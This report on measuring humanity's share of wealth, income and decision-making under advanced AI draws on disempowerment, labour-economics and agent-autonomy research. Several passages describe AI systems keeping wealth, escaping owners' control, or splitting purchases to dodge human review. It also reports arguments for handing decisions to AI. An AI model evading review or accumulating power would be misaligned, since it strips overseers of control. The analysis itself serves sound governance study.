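# Measuring the human share of resources and decision-making under advanced AI

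## What a human share of influence is a share of

Influence is the ability to change what happens in a direction one chooses. A person can survive, and even be well off, without it. For most of history only people had influence, though they held it unevenly. AI systems now do some of the work and make some of the decisions that used to require a person. Researchers in AI safety and governance have started to ask how anyone would notice if the human share of influence became small. They mostly propose fractions, such as the share of all wealth that people own or the share of important decisions settled by human judgement. The difficulty is deciding what to count in the numerator and the denominator.

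In a hypothetical rich country some decades from now, people own most of the shares in most companies and live well on the dividends. Every company has a human board, the country has an elected parliament, and both approve nearly every proposal they receive. AI systems write those proposals, manage the companies from day to day, and choose which research gets funded. They do this well enough that a board that rejects a plan usually regrets it. Nobody has seized power, but whether people are in charge depends on which fraction one measures. With invented figures, the human share could be 90% by legal ownership, 100% by signatures, 5% by wages, and 2% by decisions that came out differently because a person wanted them to.

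### Why the share might fall

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that a society could drift into this position. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence because institutions need human labour and thought to function, which gives them a reason to look after the people who supply both. A government that lives on taxes from wages gains when its citizens are healthy and educated. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and the paper uses these "rentier states" as an example of how representation suffers when that need is weak.

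AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove the need for people to do it almost everywhere. A company or ministry that keeps people in roles where AI does better falls behind competitors that do not. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by a career-advice organisation, points out that the first adopters succeed and feel no loss of power, so their rivals follow. The pressure then spreads from one social system to the next, as companies that profit from replacing people use the money to shape policy and public opinion. None of this requires an AI system to scheme or disobey. *Position*, the version of the argument published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, concludes that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to stop the process.

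This argument is theoretical and depends mainly on the implicit part of the answer. If votes, courts and habits can keep institutions serving people who are no longer needed, most of the conclusion fails. The evidence from oil states is only suggestive, since Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterward. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters less for measurement, because if progress stalls, the measured human share should stop falling.

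### Absolute and relative disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, separately for the economy, culture and the state. In relative disempowerment, people's share of the total shrinks, though their own condition may hold steady or improve. In absolute disempowerment, their condition itself worsens, to the point of losing the means to meet basic needs.

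A small calculation shows how far the first can go without the second. Let people hold a share *s* of some stock of wealth, let the stock grow by a proportion *g*, and let people receive a share *f* of the growth. Their new share is

(*s* + *g·f*) / (1 + *g*).

Suppose people own 95 of 100 units of wealth, the economy doubles, and half of the new wealth goes to AI systems that no person controls. People now own 145 of 200 units. They are about 50% richer, but their share has dropped from 95% to 72.5%.

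*Position* still counts the relative outcome as an enormous loss of human potential and does not regard it as a safe place to stop. It notes that human flourishing takes resources that are substantial on a global scale. People who can afford everything they need today may be unable to once much richer bidders want the same land and energy.

### The choices behind the fraction

The calculation also shows why it matters whether a measure tracks a stock or a flow. The human share of total wealth (the stock) fell to 72.5%, but the human share of new wealth (the flow) was already 50%, and if nothing changes the first will keep falling towards the second. The flow gives earlier warning but is noisier, so one bad year for human-owned assets may not be part of a trend.

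The numerator is harder. Take a freight company that people own and AI systems run. Everything the company does is human activity if we go by legal title, but almost none of it is if we go by who does the work. A better but much more laborious approach is to ask what would happen if the owners wanted the company to do something else. 80,000 Hours describes a board that tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price plummet, because the AI systems had the better strategy. That board can still act, but only by accepting a loss it does not want. (Human rivals already discipline boards in this way, so some of the effect is old.) The same profile describes officials who do not understand the AI systems behind public services well enough to change them successfully. They are worse off than the board, since they could not get the change they want however much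 they were willing to give up. Both the board and the officials keep their formal rights but have lost real authority, the effective control over a decision.

National accounts record the freight company's profit as a return on capital, which people own, so the figures show nothing unusual. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking AI's contribution to GDP separately from labour and capital.

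Teams of people and AI assistants also make the human share harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI assistants, argues that human workers will probably compete with such teams before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If these teams' output expresses values that a purely human team would not have chosen, and the teams win anyway because they are more efficient, then important work drifts away from human values even though people are still involved in it. A count of jobs or sign-offs would classify all of that work as human.

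Influence belongs to whoever's choice the outcome follows, so not every action by an AI system counts as AI influence. A person who tells an AI system to sell a house, and gets the sale she wanted, has exercised influence by delegation.

Even with that rule, a share can miss some losses of influence, because it assumes that whatever people lose, somebody else gains. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commenter who speaks for the Kulveit paper considers several local powers in an arms race, each with a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might start racing to make binding threats, which would make a settlement impossible. In the second case, every AI system obeys a human and the human share is 100%, yet nobody can get the peace that they would all prefer. The commenter is unsure which would happen, and says it is an open question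 whether problems of collective action become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Detecting this kind of loss requires a measure of what people can bring about, rather than a share. That measure will not start at 100% either, since even now a majority of voters cannot reliably get a particular data centre switched off.

### Influence, welfare, survival and permanence

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the state of humanity by three separate quantities: biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and meaningful agency, which is close to what this report means by influence. One can be high while another is low. A large, healthy and prosperous population could have no say over where its civilisation goes, while the survivors of a terrible catastrophe could keep every means of rebuilding and of choosing what to rebuild.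 Data on incomes or life expectancy therefore cannot replace data on influence.

They also separate the level of influence from the permanence of its loss, and this is the more useful distinction for anyone who wants to measure something. They write the level at time *t* as *H*(*t*), a number between 0 (no meaningful influence) and 1 (strong influence). For permanence they use a conditional probability,

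*Q* = P(people keep or regain influence | *F*),

where *F* is some specified hazardous process, which may be as slow as decades of delegation. A low *H* describes the present. A low *Q* is a forecast that the loss will probably be permanent. Neither one proves that the point of no return has passed, and for that claim Sienicki and Sienicki require an account of why no realistic way back remains.

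Suppose two countries hand their electricity grids to AI systems. One keeps trained operators and manual switches, and the other gives up both. The day after the handover, *H* is the same in both countries, but *Q* differs. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore do not count temporary delegation, or even dependence, as disempowerment. They acknowledge that *H* is shorthand with no calibrated scale, and that it does not specify how influence is spread among people, so a high value could describe a world in which a handful of people decide everything.

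### The candidate measures and four tests

The oldest candidates are economic. The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work, and the ownership share is the part of all capital that people legally own, directly or through institutions. A decision share is the part of consequential decisions that human judgement settles, with each decision counted equally or weighted by its stakes. Kulveit and colleagues propose a related measure, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Measures of veto power identify who can stop a proposal and which groups of people can settle a collective choice by agreeing among themselves. The direction share is the part of new investment or research effort whose purpose people choose. Empowerment is a formal measure of how many different outcomes or goals an agent can reliably bring about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving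 AI* (2026) builds a metric of this kind for human power, based on the goals people might conceivably pursue, for an AI system to increase.

Four tests make these candidates comparable.

1. Does the measure tell delegation that people can take back from real loss? In the example of the two grids, a measure that gives both countries the same reading fails. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists a version of this problem, how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, among the research priorities it takes over from Kulveit and colleagues.
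2. Does it move early? The same paper warns that the decreases may be too subtle for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority. A measure that drops only afterwards is of use to historians.
3. Can anyone observe it? Statistical offices publish the labour share. Nobody publishes the number of decisions that a human preference changed.
4. Can an institution satisfy it on paper alone? A law that requires a human signature on every loan would raise the human share of signed loan decisions to 100% overnight, and might change no loan.

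The third and fourth tests are in tension. Titles, votes and signatures are easy to observe because institutions record them, but an institution can keep producing these records after the people named in them have lost any real influence. Measures of effective influence are less prone to this problem, but they usually depend on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

### Whether a falling share is bad

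Measuring the human share cannot settle whether a fall in it is bad, and some writers think it need not be. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett (2025) distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humanity's relative share of wealth, status and decision-making declines, perhaps to a very low level, while people keep their rights and live alongside AI systems. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy in the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance, but many prospered because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. He holds that what a mind is made of should not decide whether it deserves freedom. Parents let children grow up and become powerful, and he sees no principled reason to refuse the same to a sufficiently sophisticated AI. He accepts practical reasons to go slowly, since AI behaviour is much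 harder to predict than that of young adults.

One reader asked him how such AI systems would ever come to own much, given that people start with all the wealth and AI labour would probably earn no more than subsistence. Barnett answered in part that loyalties lapse: an AI system that serves a billionaire may carry on after the billionaire dies, pursuing what it takes his wishes to have been. (A statistician would have to decide whether that fortune still belongs in the human column.)

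Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions because they could be wiser and more virtuous than people. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that this disenfranchises humanity by arguing that nearly all future minds may be digital, so human rule could exclude far more beings than it protects. The essay also includes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI systems direct the rest of the cosmos.

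Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the disempowerment paper, takes the opposite side in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He allows that some wiser future humanity might choose a handover after reflection, but insists that this would be very different from the one competition would produce by default. He argues that nobody yet understands consciousness or value well enough to know what a replacement would destroy, and that the destruction could be irreversible. He also questions the legitimacy of a handover, because most people want their children to inherit the future and the main ways around their refusal are force and trickery. He makes these points briefly in an appendix, while most of the essay explains why successionist views spread. One critic fairly complained that it offers psychological explanations for its opponents' views before answering them.

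Part of this disagreement is about moral worth, which data can't resolve. Another part is empirical, about whether people whose share shrinks will also end up worse off in absolute terms. Barnett's peaceful scenario requires a legal system that keeps protecting human property and lives after production no longer needs people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that protection to weaken, because they think it depended largely on the need for people. Some aristocrats stayed comfortable through industrialisation, but they lived in states that were run by other humans and kept enforcing their titles, so their example is weak evidence about a state that no longer depends on people.

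The measures are also useful to advocates of a handover. Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for one, including strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming and a trial period on low-stakes decisions. Those conditions can be enforced only while people can still refuse an AI system that does not meet them.

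## Share of wealth and income

People get income by working and by owning things. If the labour share of national income is *L*, the remainder, 1 − *L*, goes to the owners of capital, which means everything productive besides labour: machines, buildings, software, data centres, land. Suppose that people own a fraction *w* of all capital, and that their capital earns the same return as whatever AI systems own. Then

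human income share = *L* + *w*(1 − *L*).

If the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.02 while people own all the capital, the human share of income stays at 1, because people as a group gain in profit, rent and interest what they lose in wages. If they own half the capital, the human share falls from 0.80 to 0.51.

| Labour share | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
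| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

People's share of total income depends more on ownership as the labour share falls. A ten-point drop in *w* reduces people's share by 4 points when the labour share is 0.60, but by 9.8 points when it is 0.02.

The human share of wealth, *w*, is currently 1 almost by definition, because the law does not recognise AI systems as owners. Assets owned by companies, pension funds and governments count as human wealth because the shareholders, members and citizens are ultimately people. *w* could fall only if the law changed or if statisticians classified assets by whether a living person can direct them, rather than by legal title.

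### The labour share in official data

The latest official figure for labor's share of income in the US nonfarm business sector is 53.0%, for the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). This preliminary figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The sector accounts for about 76% of GDP and excludes government, nonprofits and households. Nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for her work and how much is a return on her shop, so the Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay for their work as employees in the same sector.

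The share is drifting down, but the statistics are too imprecise to read much into a single quarter. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second quarter at 52.8%, then a record low. The third quarter's 53.0% is higher but was also a record low, so the annual revision of the national accounts must have raised the second-quarter figure. The indexes in the November release imply that it rose to about 53.4%. They also imply that the share fell by roughly 0.9 points over the past year, which means that a routine revision was more than half as large as a year's change.

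The data also do not show how much of the fall is due to AI. In the second quarter of 2026, prices in the sector rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and hourly pay at 4.0%. When prices rise faster than pay, the labour share tends to fall, whether or not AI plays a part.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

The economist Pascual Restrepo has a model of where the labour share ends up if computers can do every kind of work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the amount of each kind of work that gets done:

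work done = human hours + (compute ÷ *α*).

Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all work with some finite amount of compute, or computing resources. The amount of compute that replaces one hour of human work is *α*. If *α* is 50 for bookkeeping, 50 units of compute do one hour of a bookkeeper's work. With AGI, all work can be automated, but automating it may not be worthwhile because compute is scarce and has other uses. Restrepo's other main premise is that the stock of compute grows without limit.

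The model depends on a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless either the quantity of that work or its value at the margin also grows indefinitely. Restrepo's possible examples include energy production, logistics, science, national security and decision making. Supplementary work is work that can stay fixed, without its price exploding, while the economy grows around it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and judicial work. (It is worth noticing that decision making is in the group that he expects AI to take over.)

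Suppose only people do some work that is a bottleneck to growth. Because the number of human hours is fixed, this work holds back the rest of the economy as it grows, and the price of the work rises until it justifies using compute to do it. Restrepo concludes that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, although people may keep working alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

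After that, people and computers add to output separately instead of depending on each other. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

output = *A*(*Q* + *C*),

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *C* is the compute needed to replace every human worker, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. Nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could replace her, so total wages are *A* times *C*, and the labour share is *C*/(*Q* + *C*). Workers in supplementary jobs that remain human earn even less than their replacement cost, since otherwise it would pay to automate those jobs too.

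Let *A* be 1 and *C* be 100. When *Q* is also 100, output is 200 and workers get half. When *Q* reaches 4,900, output is 5,000 and workers get 2%, although their wages still total 100. To gauge the possible scale, Restrepo takes the brain's estimated processing speed, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, as a rough measure of the compute needed to replace a person. Replacing eight billion people would then take at most about 10²⁸ operations a second. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ today and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. On these numbers the labour share goes to zero, but compute has to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold just to equal the human contribution.

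None of this makes workers poorer as a group in the model. Restrepo argues that a small part of the workforce could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what it produced before. If competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, such a move cannot raise total output, so these workers must be producing, and earning, at least as much where they are. The argument weakens if production also needs land or energy, because workers in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that total income from everything except compute would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. But this reply assumes human ownership, which is what *w* is supposed to measure.

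Restrepo's model does not determine who owns compute. He observes that most income goes to "owners of compute" and suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. As *L* approaches zero in the income identity, the human income share approaches *w*. His results hold for any value of *w*, so they are compatible both with every citizen owning an equal part of the data centres and with no human owning any.

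Several assumptions are open to question even for wages. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will keep growing. They note that annual improvement in microprocessors slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though graphics chips kept improving quickly for longer. They add that scarce minerals could limit growth however much compute there is. Their most relevant objection here is political. If the shareholders of AI companies turn wealth into overwhelming power, workers may no longer receive even the market value of what they produce, and the wage result would fail for a reason the model leaves out.

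The labour share also need not fall steadily. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital and labour have mostly been complements throughout industrial history. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, but hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. If AI makes most things cheap while a few important goods still need people, spending shifts towards those goods and the labour share could rise. It would collapse only once labour stopped being a bottleneck. The labour share could therefore be a misleading measure, since it might rise for years while people were losing their place in one occupation after another.

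### How an ownership share shrinks

Now let the human-owned fraction of capital vary over time and call it *x* (it is the *w* of the income identity). Human-owned capital grows at the rate *gH* and AI-owned capital at the rate *gA*. The ratio of human to AI wealth is *x*/(1 − *x*), and it grows at the difference between the two rates. Differentiating its logarithm gives

(d*x*/d*t*) / (*x*(1 − *x*)) = *gH* − *gA*,

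and hence

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*gH* − *gA*).

Only the gap between the growth rates of human and AI-owned wealth affects the human share. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and AI-owned wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than theirs. The ratio of human to AI-owned wealth falls from 99 to 1, where the shares are equal, in ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 years. If human wealth grows at 10% a year and AI-owned wealth at 15%, human wealth grows roughly 9,800-fold over that period, but its share still falls to half because AI-owned wealth grows about 970,000-fold.

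The human share of wealth gives little warning because it falls slowly at first. It drops by only 0.05 percentage points in the first year and is still about 91% after 46 years, halfway through the period. It then falls another 41 points over the next 46 years. A statistical office would do better to publish the gap between the growth rates, or the ratio of human to AI wealth on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the ratio falls in a straight line from the start, so the trend would be as visible in the first decade as in the ninth.

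Wealth can also pass from people to AI systems directly. They might receive bequests, keep fees for their services, or steal. If a fraction *ℓ* of human-owned wealth leaks away every year, the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*gH* − *gA*) − *ℓx*.

With equal growth rates and a leak of 1% a year, the human share halves in about 69 years. The share also falls fastest at the start. Starting from 99%, it drops by almost one percentage point in the first year, about twenty times the drop caused by the growth gap in the previous example.

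Even with a leak, the human share need not fall to zero, because wealth can flow back to people. If the growth rates are equal and a tax returns a fraction *r* of AI-owned wealth to people each year, the human share settles at *r*/(*r* + *ℓ*). With a 1% leak, that is 50% for a 1% tax and 80% for a 4% tax. This assumes the tax can be collected, which is uncertain when the owners are richer and more capable than the tax office.

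### The landed aristocracy as precedent

One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay objected that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, and cited Beren Millidge's argument for why this is likely. Millidge's argument is based on the decline of Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the industrial revolution, this small class owned most of the capital, which was land, and largely controlled politics. Its wealth should have put it in an ideal position when industry needed enormous investment, but within one or two centuries it had become a minor force.

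Millidge thinks landowners fell behind because the form of capital changed. Factories, railways and steelworks earned much more than farmland and could expand much faster. Landowners could in principle have sold their land and bought a share of every new industry, but this is hard to do in practice. Even today, an index fund follows large established companies and misses most startups, where much of the growth occurs. Some of the new firms hardly needed outside money. A factory owner with a small loan could reinvest his profits until he had a very large business, and landowners never got the chance to buy in.

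Newcomers also gained wealth through ordinary trade. To take the whole gain from a new factory, a landlord would have had to charge exactly what the site was worth to the industrialist. Competition between landlords prevented this, and even a cartel would have struggled to set the right price, because landlords knew far more about wheat than about spinning machines. The industrialist therefore kept part of the gain. AI systems working in industries that people barely understand would have the same advantage over human investors. Millidge concludes that unless people capture all of the value, their share will shrink towards nothing, even though they may well become richer.

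How fast the human share falls depends heavily on what leaks. A leak of 1% of *wealth* a year halves the share in 69 years, as above. A leak of 1% of *returns*, when capital grows at 10% a year, is only 0.1% of wealth a year, so the share takes about 690 years to halve. Millidge suspects that incumbents today capture less than half of new value. If half of the returns on human-owned capital went to AI systems that kept all of their own, the share would halve in 14 years. The qualitative argument is sound given its premises, but it is compatible with halving times from 14 years to about 690.

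A common reply to this argument is that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, and the best data support this for Britain. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) examined the estates that hereditary peers left at death. It found that the decline began only after the First World War and was not linked to farmland prices, and that aristocrats' fortunes followed those of other rich people. *The British aristocracy*, a summary of this research in The Conversation, reports that peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million later.

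This evidence counts against the idea that the aristocrats fell because they owned the wrong kind of capital. If they had, their fortunes should have followed the price of land, and industrialists should have escaped the decline. But the evidence does not fully refute Millidge. The records begin in 1858, when British industry was already well developed, and a family can keep its fortune while its share of a growing economy shrinks. Probate records also miss wealth held in trusts, so they may exaggerate the later fall. Britain is also a favorable case, because French, Russian and Chinese nobles mostly lost their property to revolutions. Looking only at how surviving heirs are doing leaves those nobles out.

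British peers were about as rich as they would ever be when the Parliament Act of 1911 took away the House of Lords' power to block most legislation. Someone who tracked their influence by their wealth would have missed this loss of power.

Another reply to Millidge is that AI labour could be loyal in a way that industrialists never were. If people can make AI systems do what their owners want without much loss of performance, each owner will have agents as capable as any competitor's. It would be as if a tenth of all factory founders and workers in 1800 had been wholly devoted to enriching the families who owned a tenth of the land. Information advantages would then work for the owners instead of against them, so *gH* would equal *gA* and shares would hold steady. Trammell and Patel reach a similar result by another route. In their fully automated economy, the entrepreneurs who once took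 wealth from established investors are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

The human share of wealth therefore depends mainly on whether the AI systems that found and run new companies can keep what they earn. If the law forbids this and remains effective, wealth stops passing to AI systems this way, at least in the statistics. But the fifth part of Millidge's argument would still apply. Shareholders already have little control over managers, who know the business, work on it all day and have more at stake in it than someone who owns a tiny part of every company. He expects AI managers to think faster than any shareholder and coordinate better, so that shareholders lose practical control long before they lose ownership.

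### Concentration among human owners

If people do keep the capital, the next question is how it will be divided among them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises another writer's essay, which gives a simple scenario. Everyone has access to equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth on the day AI takes over all labour becomes permanent.

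Wealth is distributed very unequally. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, they give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth. If wages vanished and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. The highest income coefficient they find on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

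Even this is probably too optimistic, because poorer households' wealth is mostly in their homes. Cheap houses contribute nothing to automated production, so company shares should gain much more value. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of all publicly traded stock held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. Private companies, which small investors mostly cannot buy into, have grown from 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

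The shares would not stay fixed either, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The equation for *x* applies to any two groups of owners. If the top 1% began with 54% of the stock and their holdings grew 2 points a year faster than everyone else's, they would own 90% in about a century. Trammell and Patel argue that wealth did not concentrate this way in the past because accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages. Full automation removes that correction. Poorer countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines for underused workers to operate.

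In all of these scenarios, the human share of ownership is 100%. It would still be 100% if one family owned everything, but almost everyone alive would then have as little economic influence as if an AI system owned it all. A country that reports its human ownership share should at least also report how that share is distributed among people.

Trammell and Patel think a highly progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries, is close to the only remedy, but they are not very hopeful about it. Capital already moves abroad more easily than workers do, and it would move much faster in a fast-growing economy. Investors who sent only their new investment to a low-tax country would need around a decade to double their holdings there at returns of 5% a year, but only a year at returns of 100%.

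### What titles leave out

Suppose that a society avoids all of this, and people own every asset and own it fairly equally. Whether they can steer anything still depends on whether legal title gives them control, and the main weakness of the ownership share is that it does not measure this. If an owner hands her company to AI managers, the share stays at 100%, which is right if she can take the company back and a serious error if she cannot. The labour share also fails to distinguish what people have delegated from what they have lost, but it errs in the opposite direction. It falls whenever AI takes over paid work, whether people could resume the work next week or have forgotten how to do it.

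Human ownership is also easy to maintain on paper. A law that bars AI systems from owning property would fix *w* at 1 permanently without changing who runs the companies. People could hold title as nominees for assets they never direct. Faking the labour share would take more money, but a government could do it by paying people generous salaries for unnecessary jobs.

The labour share is easy to observe because quarterly figures go back nearly 80 years, but ownership is much harder to measure. No statistical agency records the capital that AI systems own or effectively control, and even investors struggle to price private companies whose value lies in secret technology. Trammell and Patel could not find a direct estimate of the Gini coefficient for American stock ownership, so they calculated one from data on broad groups of households.

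Ownership will arguably become a better guide to influence, because AI labour makes money more effective. Today a billionaire can fail at a project because the best engineers do not want to work for him. If he can rent equally good AI engineers, his money buys results much more directly. This seems right as long as he can tell whether the AI engineers are building what he asked for, and can do something about it if they are not.

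The labour share may matter differently for people's influence than for their income. Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions look after people partly because they need them. The labour share is a rough measure of that need, and it can fall almost to zero while dividends keep every household comfortable. Restrepo's title, "We Won't Be Missed", refers to the same idea: if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world their absence would make little difference. Workers there could no longer exert pressure by striking.

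Trammell and Patel do not accept that political power must follow. They suggest that people who can do enough damage can gain a say in how laws are made, even if they are no longer needed for production, and that a society could deliberately keep this ability widely shared. The reader who cited Millidge answered that this would work badly against a state that runs on machines, because biological weapons mainly threaten humans and a government that feared its citizens would have a reason to reduce their numbers or their freedom. That objection seems stronger than the suggestion. It leaves voting and the law as the main protection for people who live on dividends, so the value of their shares depends on who makes the decisions.

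## Share of consequential decisions

A decision share is the proportion of consequential decisions that are settled by human judgement. It measures people's say in decisions directly, whereas shareholders can own all of a company without having any say in which factory it closes.

### Building the fraction

Somebody first has to list the decisions that fell within some period. Each decision then needs a weight, *w*, for what is at stake, and a score, *h*, for how far human judgement settled it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The share is

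decision share = (sum of *w* × *h*) ÷ (sum of *w*).

Suppose a company makes 1,000 purchasing decisions in a year. AI makes 990 of them, worth $100 each, and people make the other 10, worth $1 million each. The human share is 1% by count but about 99% by dollar value, because the AI purchases total $99,000 and the human purchases total $10 million.

Now suppose an AI system recommends the large purchases and a person reviews each recommendation. If the review would change the outcome in only 30% of the cases where it should, each large decision scores 0.3 instead of 1, and the effective share is about 30%. The company's records would be the same in both cases, because a person signed for all ten.

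This 30% is the share of the AI system's errors that people catch, not the share of its recommendations that they reject. If the system is wrong once in a hundred times, a reviewer who catches 30% of its errors rejects 0.3% of its recommendations, and a perfect reviewer rejects 1%. Both approve nearly everything, so telling them apart by their approval rates would require a very long record.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, suggests dividing the number of points where a workflow must stop for a person by the number of consequential decisions in it. This ratio gives every decision the same weight and counts each stop as human involvement, whatever the person does there.

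### Weights and units

Weighting decisions by money is convenient for purchases but works poorly for parole or child custody. In a hospital where people sign the contracts and AI does most of the diagnosing, the human share would be high if decisions were weighted by cost, because building contracts and equipment would dominate, but low if they were weighted by years of life at stake, because diagnosis would dominate. The organisation itself will usually choose the weights, since nobody else has the list of decisions, and it may prefer those that make it look better. A regulator could at least ask for the share under several sets of weights.

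The measured human share also depends on what counts as one decision. If a company requires a person to review any purchase above $50,000, an AI buyer could split a $10 million purchase into 1,000 orders of $10,000 and avoid human review without breaking the rule. A count would then record 1,000 AI decisions instead of one human decision. Weighting by money limits the distortion, because the orders still add up to $10 million. Companies could also split decisions to inflate the human count, for example by having staff confirm every line of an order separately.

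Many small decisions can also result from one large one. If an AI system rejects 100,000 loan applications by the same criterion, the consequential decision was the choice of criterion. A good list would group decisions that result from the same choice and record who made it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes close to measuring a decision share. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 in which people worked with its programming agent, Claude Code. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

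Anthropic does not combine its planning and execution figures, and any combined figure would depend on how much weight each kind of decision gets. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, people would make 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 30% of the total. If each planning decision counts ten times as much as an execution decision, the human share is 56%.

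### Formal and real authority

The score *h* is harder to settle than the weights. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, includes a five-step scale on which AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an agent. The scale runs from full human control of the task to AI acting entirely on its own. The steps could be scored 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, though they may not be equally far apart. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's controlling code for impact and oversight, which correspond roughly to *w* and *h*, without running the agent.

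Both methods describe how the system is set up, which may differ from how it works in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve an agent's proposals only as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than it is supposed to be under the company's policy.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this gap in 1997 as one between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to go to whoever has the information. In a simplified version of their model, a manager has to choose among many projects, most of them bad. With probability *E* she learns enough to pick the one she wants. Otherwise she relies on an AI system, which has found a good project with probability *e*, and she approves its proposal because that is better than choosing blindly. The manager signs every decision, but the AI system settles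 (1 − *E*)*e* of them, which is 76% if *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.95.

She also has less reason to stay informed as the AI system improves. Let *α* be the probability that the project the AI system proposes is also the one she would have picked. If she does the research herself, her chance of getting the project she wants rises by 1 − *eα*. With *α* at 0.9, the gain is 55 percentage points when the AI system is informed half the time (*e* = 0.5), but only 14.5 points when it is informed 95% of the time (*e* = 0.95). A sensible manager with other work to do will therefore read fewer of the files, and real authority will pass to the AI system even though no one tried to take it.

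Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI advisers. These systems sort incoming cases, propose options and condense long documents, so they affect what a manager sees as well as what she hears recommended. They can acquire real authority in this way even if managers keep the final sign-off. Park adds that the vendor trains values into the system that its customers can neither inspect nor renegotiate. (Vendors are made up of people too. To the extent that a vendor chose the result, the manager has lost influence to other humans, and a society-wide share should count it as human.)

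The model assumes that the manager pays attention when she reviews something. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how people who monitor a reliable system for long periods become less attentive and less sensitive to anything abnormal. They may appear to supervise after they have given up independent judgement. If so, *h* can fall over the years even if the staff, rules and software stay the same.

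### Evidence from agents and assistants

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in over 40%.

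Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work that follows one instruction.) Anthropic attributes this to people monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. If so, a measure based on approvals would overstate the loss of human control, because part of the drop in approvals reflects a change in how people supervise.

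This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). A log would record the user's choice as a human decision even though Claude had drawn up the options.

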